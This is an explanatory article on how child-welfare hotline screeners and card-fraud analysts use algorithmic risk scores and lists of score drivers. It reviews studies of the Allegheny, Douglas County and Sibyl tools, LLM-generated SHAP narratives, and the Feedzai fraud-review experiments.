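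### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. A screener takes the call, looks up the family's records, runs the tool and recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor then decides. The state requires an immediate investigation of some allegations, so the score matters only where the county has a choice. According to Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018), the hotline received 15,768 reports in 2017 and had 34 screeners and supervisors. A typical report took them 30 to 60 minutes.

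The version in use in 2018 used more than 100 inputs per child from 21 sources of linked records, including child-protection files, publicly funded mental-health and addiction treatment, and county jail bookings. A logistic regression, which is a weighted sum converted into a probability, produced two scores from 1 to 20 for each child. One predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated. The other predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county didn't investigate. The screen showed only the highest score of any child in the report, on a picture of a thermometer.

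The county could have shown the drivers without much technical difficulty, because explaining a weighted sum doesn't require SHAP or LIME. It would still have had to choose a baseline and group the overlapping inputs.

Screeners could open many of the underlying records, but they had no indication of which ones had moved the score. Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), an evaluation the county commissioned, reports that searching the linked records usually took 10 to 15 minutes but could take an hour or several for a family with a long history. In a survey for the same evaluation, more than 60% of screeners said they rarely or never searched further when the score was high. Most of them explained that the score already used those data or that they had already searched. If the screen had named a driver, they would at least have known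 which entry to reopen.

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) report in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* that a hotline score of 18 or more brought up a message that an investigation was mandatory. Supervisors who disagreed had to override it and write down their reasons, which the designers intended to make staff stop and think. The county puts "mandatory" in quotation marks because supervisors have full discretion. In the tool's first full year, supervisors sent investigators in 63% of the cases with mandatory scores and 30% of those with low scores. These figures show that staff decisions often matched the scores, but not that the scores changed those decisions. The share of all reports that the county investigated hardly changed, from 41.7% the year before to 42.2%.

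The county shows the score only to screeners and their supervisors. It withholds the score from investigators and courts, partly so that a high number does not stigmatise a family. A supervisor who orders an investigation because of the score therefore can't easily explain the decision to the caseworker who must carry it out. Some staff told Kawakami and colleagues that they wanted help justifying decisions to the people affected, which a number alone did not give them.

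### Why the county told staff so little

Kawakami and colleagues report that Allegheny published detailed documents about the tool on its website but deliberately gave its own staff very little information about it. They say the designers and administrators worried that staff who knew how the model worked might adjust entries to get the score they wanted. The researchers cite no county document for this motive, but they agree that the risk is real in child protection.

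Staff had limited room to do this. The software took most inputs directly from records, and screeners could not change a score by hand. But they did choose the type of allegation and which people to add to a case. A screener who thought a family was safe could leave out a father with a long record, which might lower the score but would leave the file incomplete.

Secrecy did not entirely prevent this kind of behaviour. One worker had never seen a list of drivers but believed that the type of allegation affected the score. This worker adjusted entries with the score in mind, not wanting "to go super crazy on allegations" if that would raise it unfairly. The secrecy was also incomplete, since the county's published methodology included the model's weights. Kawakami and colleagues doubt whether withholding information achieved its purpose. Logging changed entries and repeated runs would address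 the county's fear more directly, without keeping staff ignorant. The people being scored might also try to game the system, but a list that only staff can see does much less to encourage that.

### What staff worked out for themselves

Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors. They watched screeners take 32 calls, only seven of which led to a recommendation using the tool. They also watched two supervisors make 14 decisions. The study is therefore much better evidence of what staff believed than of how often the score changed a decision.

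Most of the staff knew little about the tool's inputs, even after using it for years. As a game, screeners would read a family's history, bet on the score and then run the tool. They also experimented, for example by running the tool without a relative and then again with the relative included. They often predicted the score accurately, but their ideas about individual inputs were less accurate. The researchers compared some of these ideas with the published model.

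| What many or some staff believed | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Earlier reports raise the score | They had a positive weight |
| Younger alleged victims score higher | Largely correct |
| More people on a case raise the score | More parents, victims and alleged perpetrators raised it, but more children lowered it |
| Use of public services raises the score | Substance-abuse records raised it slightly, records of neurotic disorders lowered it slightly, and the model had not used welfare records since November 2018 |
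| The current allegation has little or no effect | The model had used broad types of allegation since 2018 |

The 2018 display could have led screeners to think, mistakenly, that having more children on a case raises the score. Suppose two siblings score 12 and 16, so the screen shows 16. The screener adds a third child, and the larger number of children lowers the siblings' scores to 11 and 15. But the third child has a long history and scores 18, so the screen now shows 18. Anyone watching would conclude that the larger number of children raised the score. Adding a person to a case also adds that person's records, so re-running the score can't separate the effect of the headcount from the effect of the history.

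Wrong beliefs like these can affect decisions, because staff used them to judge whether a score was too high or too low. One supervisor said that public assistance and criminal history drove high scores, and argued that neither meant a child was in danger. A supervisor who discounted a high score because the family received welfare would have been correcting for an input the model no longer used.

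An earlier survey was much more reassuring. Allegheny County reports that in early 2017, 89% of screeners told the evaluators they understood the content of the data sources behind the score. Only 18 people answered, and the model and some of the staff had changed by the time Kawakami's team arrived. People can also sincerely say they understand a tool and still be wrong about which way an input moves the score. Asking staff to predict whether a few inputs would raise or lower the score would be a better test than asking whether they understand.

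Several workers wanted to see more information on the screen. One screener wanted something like "just knowing these are the top three things influencing the score", which would make the tool feel collaborative instead of "telling me what to do". Another expected to pay more attention to the score if it were clearer where it came from. Others wanted to know which relative had contributed most, or to remove something from the calculation and see how the score changed. Staff found scores between about 10 and 14 especially hard to use and generally ignored them.

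Nobody tested whether granting these requests would improve decisions. A list of drivers also could not have settled the staff's most basic objection. They were trying to decide whether a child was safe now, while the tool predicted foster care within two years. Some thought this was the wrong thing to predict at a hotline.

### A faulty input and the staff who overrode it

In Allegheny, a technical glitch caused the live system to miscalculate some of the model's inputs, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied these cases in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) and found that staff were less likely to follow the displayed score when it was wrong, even where going against it required a supervisor's approval.

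Staff did this without seeing any drivers. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggested that staff were checking scores against information the model did not have, and Kawakami's team later watched them do so. In one case, a high score seemed to come mainly from the father's records. The screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child, and the staff overrode the score. In other cases, screeners suspected that separated parents were reporting each other out of spite, which would raise the number of earlier reports even though the child was in no more danger.

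The glitch study compares many decisions, so it does not show that staff caught every wrong score or realised there was a glitch. An override also corrects only one case. If the system miscounts earlier reports, it will keep producing wrong scores for other families until somebody traces the error to its source. A list of drivers with their values could help, because a screener who sees "nine earlier reports" and finds four in the file can report a specific fault.

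Without seeing the drivers, staff could say only that a score looked wrong. In the follow-up survey by Hornby Zeller Associates, 72% of the screeners said scores occasionally seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said this happened a moderate amount of the time. One supervisor later told Kawakami's team about a score that fell from 14 to 7 even though apparently nobody had changed anything. The tool had a field for feedback, but staff complained that the replies mostly explained why the score was right, and some stopped sending feedback.

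Staff who recognise a wrong score also have to feel free to act on it. Workers knew that an analytics team held monthly meetings about overrides, and several believed they would get into trouble for overriding too often. Some admitted occasionally following the score against their own judgement. Others may have underestimated its influence. One screener claimed never to have changed a recommendation because of the score, but did so while a researcher was watching, even though the score was too low to make an investigation mandatory.

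### Douglas County: explanations based on the wrong data

Staff in Colorado also invented explanations, and researchers have recordings of them doing it. Douglas County introduced a related tool, the Douglas County Decision Aide, which used 460 inputs to predict whether a child would be removed from home within two years. Teams of caseworkers met to review reports, and the county randomly decided which teams could see the score. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 reports, only some of which had gone to a team that could see the score.

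Their article appeared in January 2026, but the recordings come from soon after the tool's introduction, before the teams moved to online meetings during the pandemic. The county has since updated the tool.

The screen showed the score on a dial, beside a chart of the share of children removed from home at each score. Children scoring below 9 had a less than 5% chance of being removed, compared with 35% for those scoring 20. Caseworkers discussed only the score and ignored the percentages. Like their colleagues in Allegheny, they tried to guess the score before seeing it. They found mid-range scores useless, and one caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number".

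In a compulsory three-hour training session, caseworkers were told that the tool used past child-protection reports and records of public benefits. It didn't use parents' criminal records, but caseworkers checked those at the start of each review and often assumed that the tool did too. One expected a high score because a parent had been in trouble with the law. Another said a score was probably low because the family's history contained only a drink-driving charge, whereas the real concern was a recent divorce and its aftermath. The tool did ignore the current report, as this caseworker thought, but it hadn't counted the charge either.

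General training had evidently not prevented this. Some caseworkers admitted that they had not read the materials, and even a careful reader could easily forget which of 460 inputs came from where. A short list of drivers on the screen would have reminded them while they were trying to explain a score. The list would not have included criminal charges, although a caseworker might still have assumed that charges counted a little, but not enough to make the list.

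Caseworkers mostly speculated about the tool when they disagreed with it. Eiermann and colleagues found no case of a team questioning a score that matched its own view. When a score was unexpectedly high, teams said the tool gave too much weight to old reports or alcohol, or lacked context. These objections were often reasonable, since the tool did not take the latest allegation into account. But a team that questions only the scores it disagrees with will miss errors in the scores that match its view.

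The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a score. In the first, a team had decided not to investigate a report of physical abuse. After seeing a score of 16, it reconsidered an injury it already knew about, which might have had an innocent cause, and decided to investigate. In the second, a score of 20 made a team uncomfortable about closing a report of sexual abuse on the grounds that the child already had an open case, so it contacted the colleagues handling that case and proposed a joint investigation.

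The study also found no statistical link between scores and decisions, but this is weaker evidence than the transcripts because the sample was small. By a rough calculation from the published estimate, a score ten points higher could have raised the odds of an investigation by more than half without the study detecting it. Eiermann and colleagues mention that the larger trial in Douglas County found suggestive evidence that teams were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases when they could see the score.

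### A trial in which a score alone helped

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) found that a score can benefit children even if staff can't explain it and seldom follow it. The randomised trial took place in another large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022 and included 4,681 children. Its tool also predicted removal from home within two years, mostly from the past child-protection history of the child and other members of the household. Staff could look up nearly all of this information themselves. The tool condensed it into a score from 1 to 20 for each child and displayed the family's highest score most prominently.

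The trial randomly assigned families to two groups, and a family normally stayed in the same group if someone reported it again. Teams of about six workers reviewed each report. They could see the score for roughly half of the families and worked as before for the rest. The teams didn't have to follow the score, but their notes mentioned it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

Grimon and Mills then matched the children to statewide hospital records, which covered admissions and emergency-room visits. Children in the group without scores had an average of 0.21 injury-related visits during the follow-up period. Those in the group with scores had 0.06 fewer, or 29% less. The share of children with the most extreme records of harm, as measured by an index of several kinds of hospital visit, was also about two-thirds lower in the group with scores.

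The teams investigated about 30% of cases with or without the score, so they did not achieve this by investigating more families. They were also no more likely to investigate high-scoring children when they could see the score. But they seem to have chosen better which cases to investigate. Among children they did not investigate, those in the group with scores later came to less harm. When they did investigate, caseworkers found injuries in about 11% of cases with the score and 6% without it.

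The authors argue that the score helped by saving mental effort. A team normally has to piece together a family's history from scattered records while considering a new allegation. The score summarized that history, so teams could concentrate on what it left out. The notes offer some support for this. When teams had the score, they were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody arrangements, and about four points more likely to use words that placed events in time, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, including those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

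This is the least secure part of the evidence. When the researchers registered the trial, they did not know they would have the notes. They first tried two standard methods of text analysis and found no patterns, then chose groups of words that fitted their theory. They also can't rule out a simpler explanation, that seeing any score, high or low, reminded teams to think about the family's history.

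The 29% figure is also uncertain. It comes from the 3,431 children who joined in the first year. The researchers chose this subgroup to allow enough time for hospital visits to occur, but they had not specified it in advance. When they included all 4,681 children, the improvement in their overall index of harm shrank from 0.061 to 0.049 standard deviations and was only marginally significant. Even within the subgroup, the published standard error implies that the true reduction in injury visits could be anywhere between about 6% and 51%. The team also had to drop 238 children because of errors in the assignment software, although the two groups still looked similar at the start. Two academics who had helped to develop the Allegheny tool led the wider research programme that included the trial, and one of them also led the development of this tool.

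The result still deserves a lot of weight because it measures what happened to children, while most studies in this field measure only what reviewers did. It also raises a doubt about Allegheny's mandatory message. Grimon and Mills estimate that requiring an investigation of every child with a score of 20 would have increased investigations by a fifth but brought little further benefit, because teams that could see the score were already finding most of the children at serious risk.

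### Why neither Colorado study settles the question of drivers

The two Colorado studies conflict less than they first appear to. In both counties, staff used their own judgement and rarely deferred to the score. But they saw it at different points in the discussion and knew different amounts about it.

| | Allegheny | Douglas County | Grimon and Mills's county |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | More than 100 per child in 2018 | 460 | Several hundred |
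| Use of the current report | Broad type of allegation, since 2018 | None | None |
| When staff saw the score | Before the screener's recommendation | After the team had discussed the case and reached an initial view | After hearing the allegation, before deliberating |
| What staff knew about the inputs | Very little | Some general training, which many had not absorbed | What the tool included and left out |
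| Drivers on the screen | None | None | None |

In Douglas County, teams had already reached a view when they opened the score, so they mainly explained away surprising numbers. In the trial county, teams saw the score before deliberating, when it could still influence the discussion. Workers there had also contributed to the tool's design and, according to Grimon and Mills, knew what it left out. Either difference could help explain why staff in the trial county used the score more productively. The studies also measured different things, and a transcript might not reveal a slight shift of attention that changed a few decisions in a hundred.

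Both studies compared having a score with having no score, so neither can show what a list of drivers would have added. That would have required a third group of staff who saw the drivers too, as in the experiment on fraud analysts by Jesus and colleagues. A prototype called Sibyl lists drivers for child-protection screeners, but neither county used it.

Showing the drivers could plausibly have helped or hurt. It would have corrected the false belief about criminal records in Douglas County, and might have helped Allegheny's staff find a faulty input. But if the score worked in the trial by letting teams set aside the family's history, a list made up mostly of old reports could have turned their attention back to it. Drivers would also have made it easier for teams to justify dismissing a score they disliked. One Douglas County team closed a case with a score of 19, reasoning that the earlier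 concerns were in the past and the agency had already investigated them. A list of old reports would have made that decision easier to defend, whether or not it was sound.

Only a much larger trial could use hospital records to determine whether adding the drivers reduces child injuries. Suppose that adding them prevented a further 0.03 injury visits per child, half the effect that Grimon and Mills found for the score. To measure this with the same relative precision, a trial comparing the score alone with the score and its drivers would need about four times as many children as theirs, or nearly 14,000. At the rate their county enrolled families, that would take about four years.

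## A child-protection screen that lists the drivers

Researchers at MIT built a prototype called Sibyl that shows screeners the main drivers of a child's risk score, as some of Allegheny's staff had wanted. In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) describe a year of work with 19 social workers and supervisors in Larimer County, Colorado. The county was introducing a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years, using a weighted sum with 461 possible inputs. The team was not fully independent, because one member, Rhema Vaithianathan, had developed the score.

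### How the screeners worked

The researchers first spent two days watching screeners decide cases without the score. A team spent five to ten minutes on each report, mostly going through the details, and then discussed the decision for a minute or two. Screeners spent much of the time weighing risk factors, such as an adult's criminal record, against protective factors, such as a mother's efforts to keep an aggressive partner away from her children.

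In a later simulation, three teams each decided seven to nine real past reports, this time with the score. The teams tended to ignore the score when it contradicted their judgment, and had no good way to resolve the disagreement. One team looked at a family's history again to work out why the score was so high. Another said it did not know enough about what the score meant to use it properly, and worried that people would look at the number and stop thinking critically.

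The researchers also considered whether the score might predict the wrong thing. They ruled this out because the score's developers had designed it to be relevant. That is a weak reason, since some of Allegheny's screeners made the same objection to a similar score, and listing the drivers would not resolve it.

### Five ways to explain a score

The team designed five screens and showed them to the screeners. It then tested four of the screens, first with 12 data and social scientists, to find obvious faults, and then with 13 screeners. Participants watched a short video and received seven cases, each with a real description of the alleged abuse (names changed), a score and the Sibyl screens. They decided whether to investigate each case, and said how much they trusted the score and which screens had helped. The screeners completed 73 case analyses and the scientists 75.

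| Screen | What it shows | Screeners found it helpful | Scientists found it helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions | How far each input raised or lowered this score | 92% | 91% |
| What-if changes | The new score if the user changes some inputs | 16% | 23% |
| Past children with the same score | Their inputs, and how many were removed from home | 21% | 8% |
| Overall importance | Which inputs matter most to the model in general | 0% | 0% |
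| Similar past cases | What happened to children with similar inputs | Not tested | Not tested |

The contribution list used SHAP and drew a bar for each input, red if it raised the score and blue if it lowered it. It matched the screeners' existing practice of listing and weighing risk and protective factors. Screeners thought the screens about the model in general held too much information for a quick decision but might be useful in training. The contribution list also opened first, which may have helped it, though probably not enough to explain such a wide gap.

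In the interviews, screeners had asked for what-if explanations. When they saw the screen, they worried that people would take it as advice on making a child safer, although it shows only how the model's score changes.

The screeners objected more strongly to the comparison with similar cases. The software found past children with similar inputs and showed their reports, investigations and removals on a timeline. The researchers had expected this to build trust. But the screeners' profession discourages deciding one case by its resemblance to another, and they feared bias and self-fulfilling prophecies. If earlier teams had been too quick to remove children from a certain kind of family, for instance, the timelines would make removal look normal for the next such family. The match could also be superficial, because the software weighted every input equally. The researchers left this screen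 out of the test, although county officials thought it could help them review odd scores afterwards.

The screeners' comments also give some reason for caution about the popular list. Their most common reason for trusting the score was that it agreed with their own view. Five comments mentioned how many factors the screen listed, for example "very few risk factors". Counting factors is a poor way to read the list, because one large contribution can outweigh several small ones and the designer decides how many to display. The scientists, who had no experience of screening, said the score affected their decision "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46% of cases, compared with 16% for the screeners. One scientist wrote that they could not follow the description and so would "completely defer to the model". New hotline recruits, who also lack experience, might do the same.

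### Rewording the list

Sibyl's users were confused even though it explained a weighted sum, which researchers usually regard as one of the easiest models to understand. Most of the confusion came from the inputs. The following list is invented, but it has the faults that Zytek and colleagues found in Sibyl and that *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) discusses further.

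| Before | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Child is less than 1 year old | TRUE | +1.5 |
| Child has siblings | FALSE | −0.6 |
| M_miss_DOB | TRUE | −0.5 |
| ref_emotional | 1 | −0.4 |
| ref_physical | 1 | −0.3 |
| Age of child | 0 | +0.3 |
| Child is between 1 and 3 years old | FALSE | +0.2 |
| ref_sexual | 0 | −0.1 |

| After | Contribution |
|---|---|
| **Raised the score** | |
| Child is under 1 year old | +2.0 |
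| **Lowered the score** | |
| Two earlier abuse referrals (average: four) | −0.8 |
| Child has no siblings | −0.6 |
| Mother's date of birth is missing from the file | −0.5 |

Both lists add up to +0.1, so the rewording has not changed what the model did. It replaces codes with ordinary words and turns "Child has siblings: FALSE" into a true statement, as the screeners requested. It also merges three inputs about age, which the developers had created for the model. In Sibyl, an age band could have a large contribution while the age itself had almost none, which looked like a contradiction.

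Grouping also combines the three referral counts, which were fourth, fifth and last in the first list, into the second-largest driver. But Zytek and colleagues warn that a developer could hide race inside a broad group called "socioeconomic factors", and nobody reading the list would know that the model had used it. That is another reason to let the reviewer expand a group into its parts.

Separating the factors that raised the score from those that lowered it matches how screeners already work, and they asked to see the two kinds side by side. It may also help with long lists, where people can give too much weight to whatever they remember best or read most recently. The researchers thought that a list starting with protective factors might lead to different decisions from one starting with risks, but they did not test this. They cut the default list to ten factors after screeners complained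 about having to look through hundreds, many of which contributed almost nothing.

The average in brackets addresses a different misunderstanding. In *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers* (Zewe, 2021), an MIT News article, Alexandra Zytek explains that three past referrals may lower a child's score, because the average child in the database has had more. A screener who sees only "three referrals" beside a blue bar may conclude that the model is broken. The average shows screeners the baseline without an explanation of SHAP.

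Some inputs make little sense even when they are clearly worded. One screener saw that two missing parental birth dates had lowered a score and wrote, "I can't imagine is protective." Deleting that line from the screen would avoid the confusion but hide that the missing dates lowered the score. The developers could retrain the model without the input, but Zytek and colleagues point out that keeping only inputs that seem meaningful to people may make a model less accurate. If the input stays in the model, the reviewer should see it, clearly labelled as missing information.

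They also distinguish between inputs that users can trace to their source and inputs that users could recalculate. "Test grade over time" clearly comes from a student's grades, but it could mean the trend or the gap between the latest grade and the average. The analysts in their computer security work found the original network logs more useful than the inputs calculated from them. Surgical teams often preferred the patient's pulse readings to an average. Sibyl's list had a search box and category filters, but its designers describe no link from an input to the entries behind it.

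The group later automated much of the rewording. *Pyreal* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes its software, which adds up the contributions of inputs that had been split up and converts numbers back to their original units. In a model of Californian house prices, a median income of "1.23" becomes $34,231, and a latitude and longitude become a neighbourhood. The researchers asked 94 people online to rate how useful the explanations were, from 1 to 5. Among people with little experience of data and none of the property business, the reworded explanations averaged 3.06 and the originals 2.40. Those who knew more about data rated the originals higher, 3.01 to 2.73.

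People who had worked in real estate are the closest match to expert screeners, and they rated the reworded house-price explanations only slightly higher than the originals (2.88 against 2.72). The written comments are more encouraging. Reviewers have to understand an input before they can dispute its influence, and readers of the original explanations asked what "-0.58 bedrooms" meant. Seven comments on the reworded explanations questioned the model's reasoning, for instance by saying that income affected the price too much, compared with only one comment on the originals.

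### Turning the list into sentences

The same group then tried having language models write the list out as prose. SHAP still calculates the contributions and the language model only describes them, unlike in hiring tools where a language model produces both the score and the reasons. *LLMs for XAI* (Zytek, Pidò and Veeramachaneni, 2024) describes a pilot in which 12 of 20 people preferred the prose and four preferred bar charts, but the researchers had picked their best-rated prose for the comparison. Participants also felt that the prose was more helpful for knowing when to trust the model, but nobody checked whether it was.

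The full system, Explingo, has two parts (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, *Explingo*, 2024). The Narrator, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, receives each input's name, value and contribution, along with a few sample explanations in the style the user wants. Given a second floor of 983 square feet and a contribution of 16,216.99, it might write that the floor adds about $16,200 to a house's price. The Grader, which also runs on GPT-4o, grades the sentence against the original figures. If the grade is too low, the software can show the ordinary chart instead.

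To check the Grader's judgement of accuracy, the researchers wrote 50 explanations, some with deliberate mistakes, and labelled them by hand. The Grader's verdicts matched 48 of the labels, and it identified 15 of the 16 inaccurate explanations. These results probably overstate its reliability, because the researchers had used the same 50 explanations to revise its instructions until its verdicts matched at least 95% of the labels.

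Accuracy also suffered when the team tried to improve the style. With the simplest instructions and no samples, every narrative passed. Adding one handwritten sample lowered the average accuracy grade from 4 out of 4 to about 3.3. Some of the low grades may have been the Grader's mistakes. Under the two best settings, it failed every narrative in a set about malicious PDF files, apparently because the samples used words such as "larger" and it had no information about typical file sizes. Reviewers need such comparisons, so the software should give both parts the averages as well as the contributions.

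*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) proposes a more precise check. A language model extracts the rank, direction and value of each input from the narrative. The system compares these with the SHAP table, then sends the narrator the details it needs to correct. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) used a similar check on five language models' explanations of 400 unfavourable predictions about borrowers, employees and students. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the right direction for 98.6% of the inputs, GPT-4.1 for 94.4% and GPT-4o mini for 71.2%.

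In 86% of the errors of direction, the model presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the bad result. In the German credit data, for example, having no checking account lowered the predicted risk, but GPT-4o mini never described it that way. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. A hotline narrator could easily make the same mistake by saying that three earlier referrals raised a score when they had lowered it, and a screener would have little reason to doubt it. The best models rarely make this error, but an agency that wants to keep children's records on its own computers may have to use a small one. Fixed sentences that the software fills in from the table would avoid the problem, though they would read less smoothly.

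### Whether decisions improved

Zytek and colleagues did not measure whether Sibyl led to better decisions. They had no group that saw the score alone, and to protect privacy they attached artificial inputs to the real case descriptions, so there were no real outcomes to compare with the screeners' choices. One comment mentioned discrepancies between the description and the screen, which the artificial data may have caused. In a real case, a discrepancy might point to a wrong record, but the study could not show whether the list helps screeners find one. The researchers saw no sign that screeners used the list to correct the model's logic. Screeners who thought a score was wrong tended to disregard it entirely.

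In 2021, the team planned to measure Sibyl's effect on decisions about real cases before preparing it for use, according to Zewe. Three years later, Zytek and colleagues still described testing Explingo's narratives in real decisions as a next step. Meanwhile, the federal Administration for Children and Families has been promoting risk scores to child-protection agencies in *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (ACF, 2026).

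An experiment on electricity forecasts gives some reason to test the prose separately from the list. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) gave forecasts and SHAP contributions to two language models acting as reviewers, sometimes with a written explanation. The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of five tasks. In one task, the researchers corrupted the inputs, and the models had to say whether each forecast was reliable. The models caught 30% of the bad forecasts without the explanations and 15% with them, because the explanations described the misleading contributions as if they made sense. Human screeners may react differently, and a child-protection case is very unlike a household's electricity use. But a wrong record would reach a hotline narrator in the same way, as an input with a correctly calculated contribution.

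## Card-fraud analysts: the data, the score and the drivers tested separately

Two linked experiments on payment fraud directly tested what a list of drivers adds to a score, which the child-protection studies could not show. The experiments used professional analysts, real payments and a model that an online retailer was already running.

The retailer's software gives every payment a fraud score from 0 to 1,000. It automatically approves payments that score below 500, about 82% of the total, and rejects those above 617, about 3%. Analysts review the payments in between, where the model is least certain. They can see the addresses, the items, the location of the buyer's device and the history of the card or account. In both experiments, the list of drivers showed the six inputs with the largest contributions, in red if they raised the score and in green if they lowered it. The researchers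 used past payments, so they already knew which were fraudulent.

### The 2021 experiment: most accurate without the score

Jesus and colleagues, most of whom worked for the fraud-detection company Feedzai, tested three analysts in three stages. The analysts first reviewed 200 payments with only the data, then 200 with the data and the score. In the last stage they also saw the drivers, reviewing 300 payments with each of three attribution methods: LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, which is for models built from decision trees. Half the payments were fraudulent, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time.

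| Screen | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Good payments blocked | Time per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

The analysts were slowest and most accurate with the data alone. Adding the score made them 15 seconds faster per payment but lowered their accuracy to about the level of guessing. Adding the drivers recovered five to nine of the eleven percentage points lost, but this improvement was not statistically significant.

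The analysts were less likely to say that LIME's lists helped them decide faster. This may be because the lists were repetitive, so analysts learned little from them. Only 34 of the model's 111 inputs appeared in LIME's lists, and one input appeared in about 90% of them.

### The 2022 experiment: realistic fraud rates and costs

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues argued that the earlier experiment differed too much from the analysts' real work. Their team included several of the same Feedzai researchers and recruited the same three analysts. This time, 15% of the payments were fraudulent, as in the retailer's real review queue. Analysts could also escalate a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, who might contact the customer.

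The team tested seven screens with 500 payments each. Two showed sham explanations. One listed model inputs picked at random, and the other listed irrelevant facts, such as the last two digits of the buyer's internet address or whether the price contained a 4.

The researchers also replaced accuracy with a measure of lost money, percent dollar regret (PDR). It is the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a share of what the retailer would have earned if every decision had been right. With the values the team chose, the formula is:

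PDR = (0.8 × value of good payments blocked + 3 × value of frauds approved) / (4 × value of all good payments)

The 4 in the denominator is the sale itself plus the customer's later purchases, which are valued at three times the sale. The team assumed that blocking a good payment has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the later purchases, so the expected loss is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the price. An approved fraud costs three times the price, because the retailer loses the item, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraud or penalties from card processors. The team based these values on the retailer's sales data and conversations with the analysts.

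Suppose an analyst reviews 20 payments of $100 each, 17 good and three fraudulent. The retailer could earn at most 17 × $400 = $6,800. If the analyst blocks two good payments and approves one fraud, the loss is 2 × $80 + $300 = $460, a PDR of 6.8%. A colleague who blocks no good payments and approves two frauds makes one fewer mistake but loses the retailer more, $600 or 8.8%.

| Screen | PDR | Time | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Good payments blocked | Declined payments that were fraud | Approved | Declined | Escalated |
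|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 30.7% | 71.7% | 22.4% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 42.0% | 80.8% | 17.0% | 2.2% |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 38.4% | 83.1% | 13.7% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 37.0% | 81.7% | 15.5% | 2.8% |
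| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 43.3% | 85.2% | 12.2% | 2.6% |
| With random inputs | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 42.0% | 85.5% | 13.3% | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 36.5% | 85.8% | 12.6% | 1.6% |

TreeSHAP is the version of SHAP for models built from decision trees. The last five screens also showed the data and the score.

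None of the differences in PDR were significant, even when the researchers tried other cost assumptions. The score made analysts much faster and more accurate, but almost all the extra accuracy came from blocking fewer good payments, which is a cheaper mistake than approving fraud. Adding real drivers to the score did not significantly improve any measure of decision quality. LIME's screen had the highest accuracy and the worst PDR. Accuracy is a poor guide here because an analyst who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were with any of the seven screens.

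### Where the extra seconds went

Analysts took 16 seconds longer per payment with TreeSHAP's drivers than with the score alone, and 14 seconds longer with TreeInterpreter's. Both differences were statistically significant. LIME's drivers added six seconds, which was not a significant difference. Over 1,000 payments, an extra 16 seconds each adds up to almost four and a half hours of work.

These times include 600 seconds added for each escalated payment, to represent the senior analyst's work. With data only, analysts escalated 5.9% of payments, which adds about 35 seconds to the average. Without the added time, analysts spent about 44 seconds on a payment with data only, 38 with the score and 48 with the score and TreeSHAP. Most of the time saved by the score therefore came from fewer escalations, and most of the delay with TreeSHAP came from analysts spending longer on the screen.

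In interviews afterwards, one analyst described reading the drivers carefully and double-checking them. Another stopped using them when they made no sense, and worked faster as a result. Some of the checking may have been more thorough than in normal work, though checking is useful if the records contain errors. But the analysts wanted drivers that were easier to verify against the rest of the data, and one suggested putting all the important details in one window to avoid scrolling, so a better layout might have reduced the delay.

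### Why the experiments disagree about the score

The score lowered accuracy by 11 points in 2021 and raised it by almost six points in 2022. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the unrealistic fraud rate in the 2021 experiment may explain the difference. Analysts who are used to seeing about one fraud in seven payments may approve too many payments when half are fraudulent. The fraud rate also affects how much each kind of mistake lowers accuracy.

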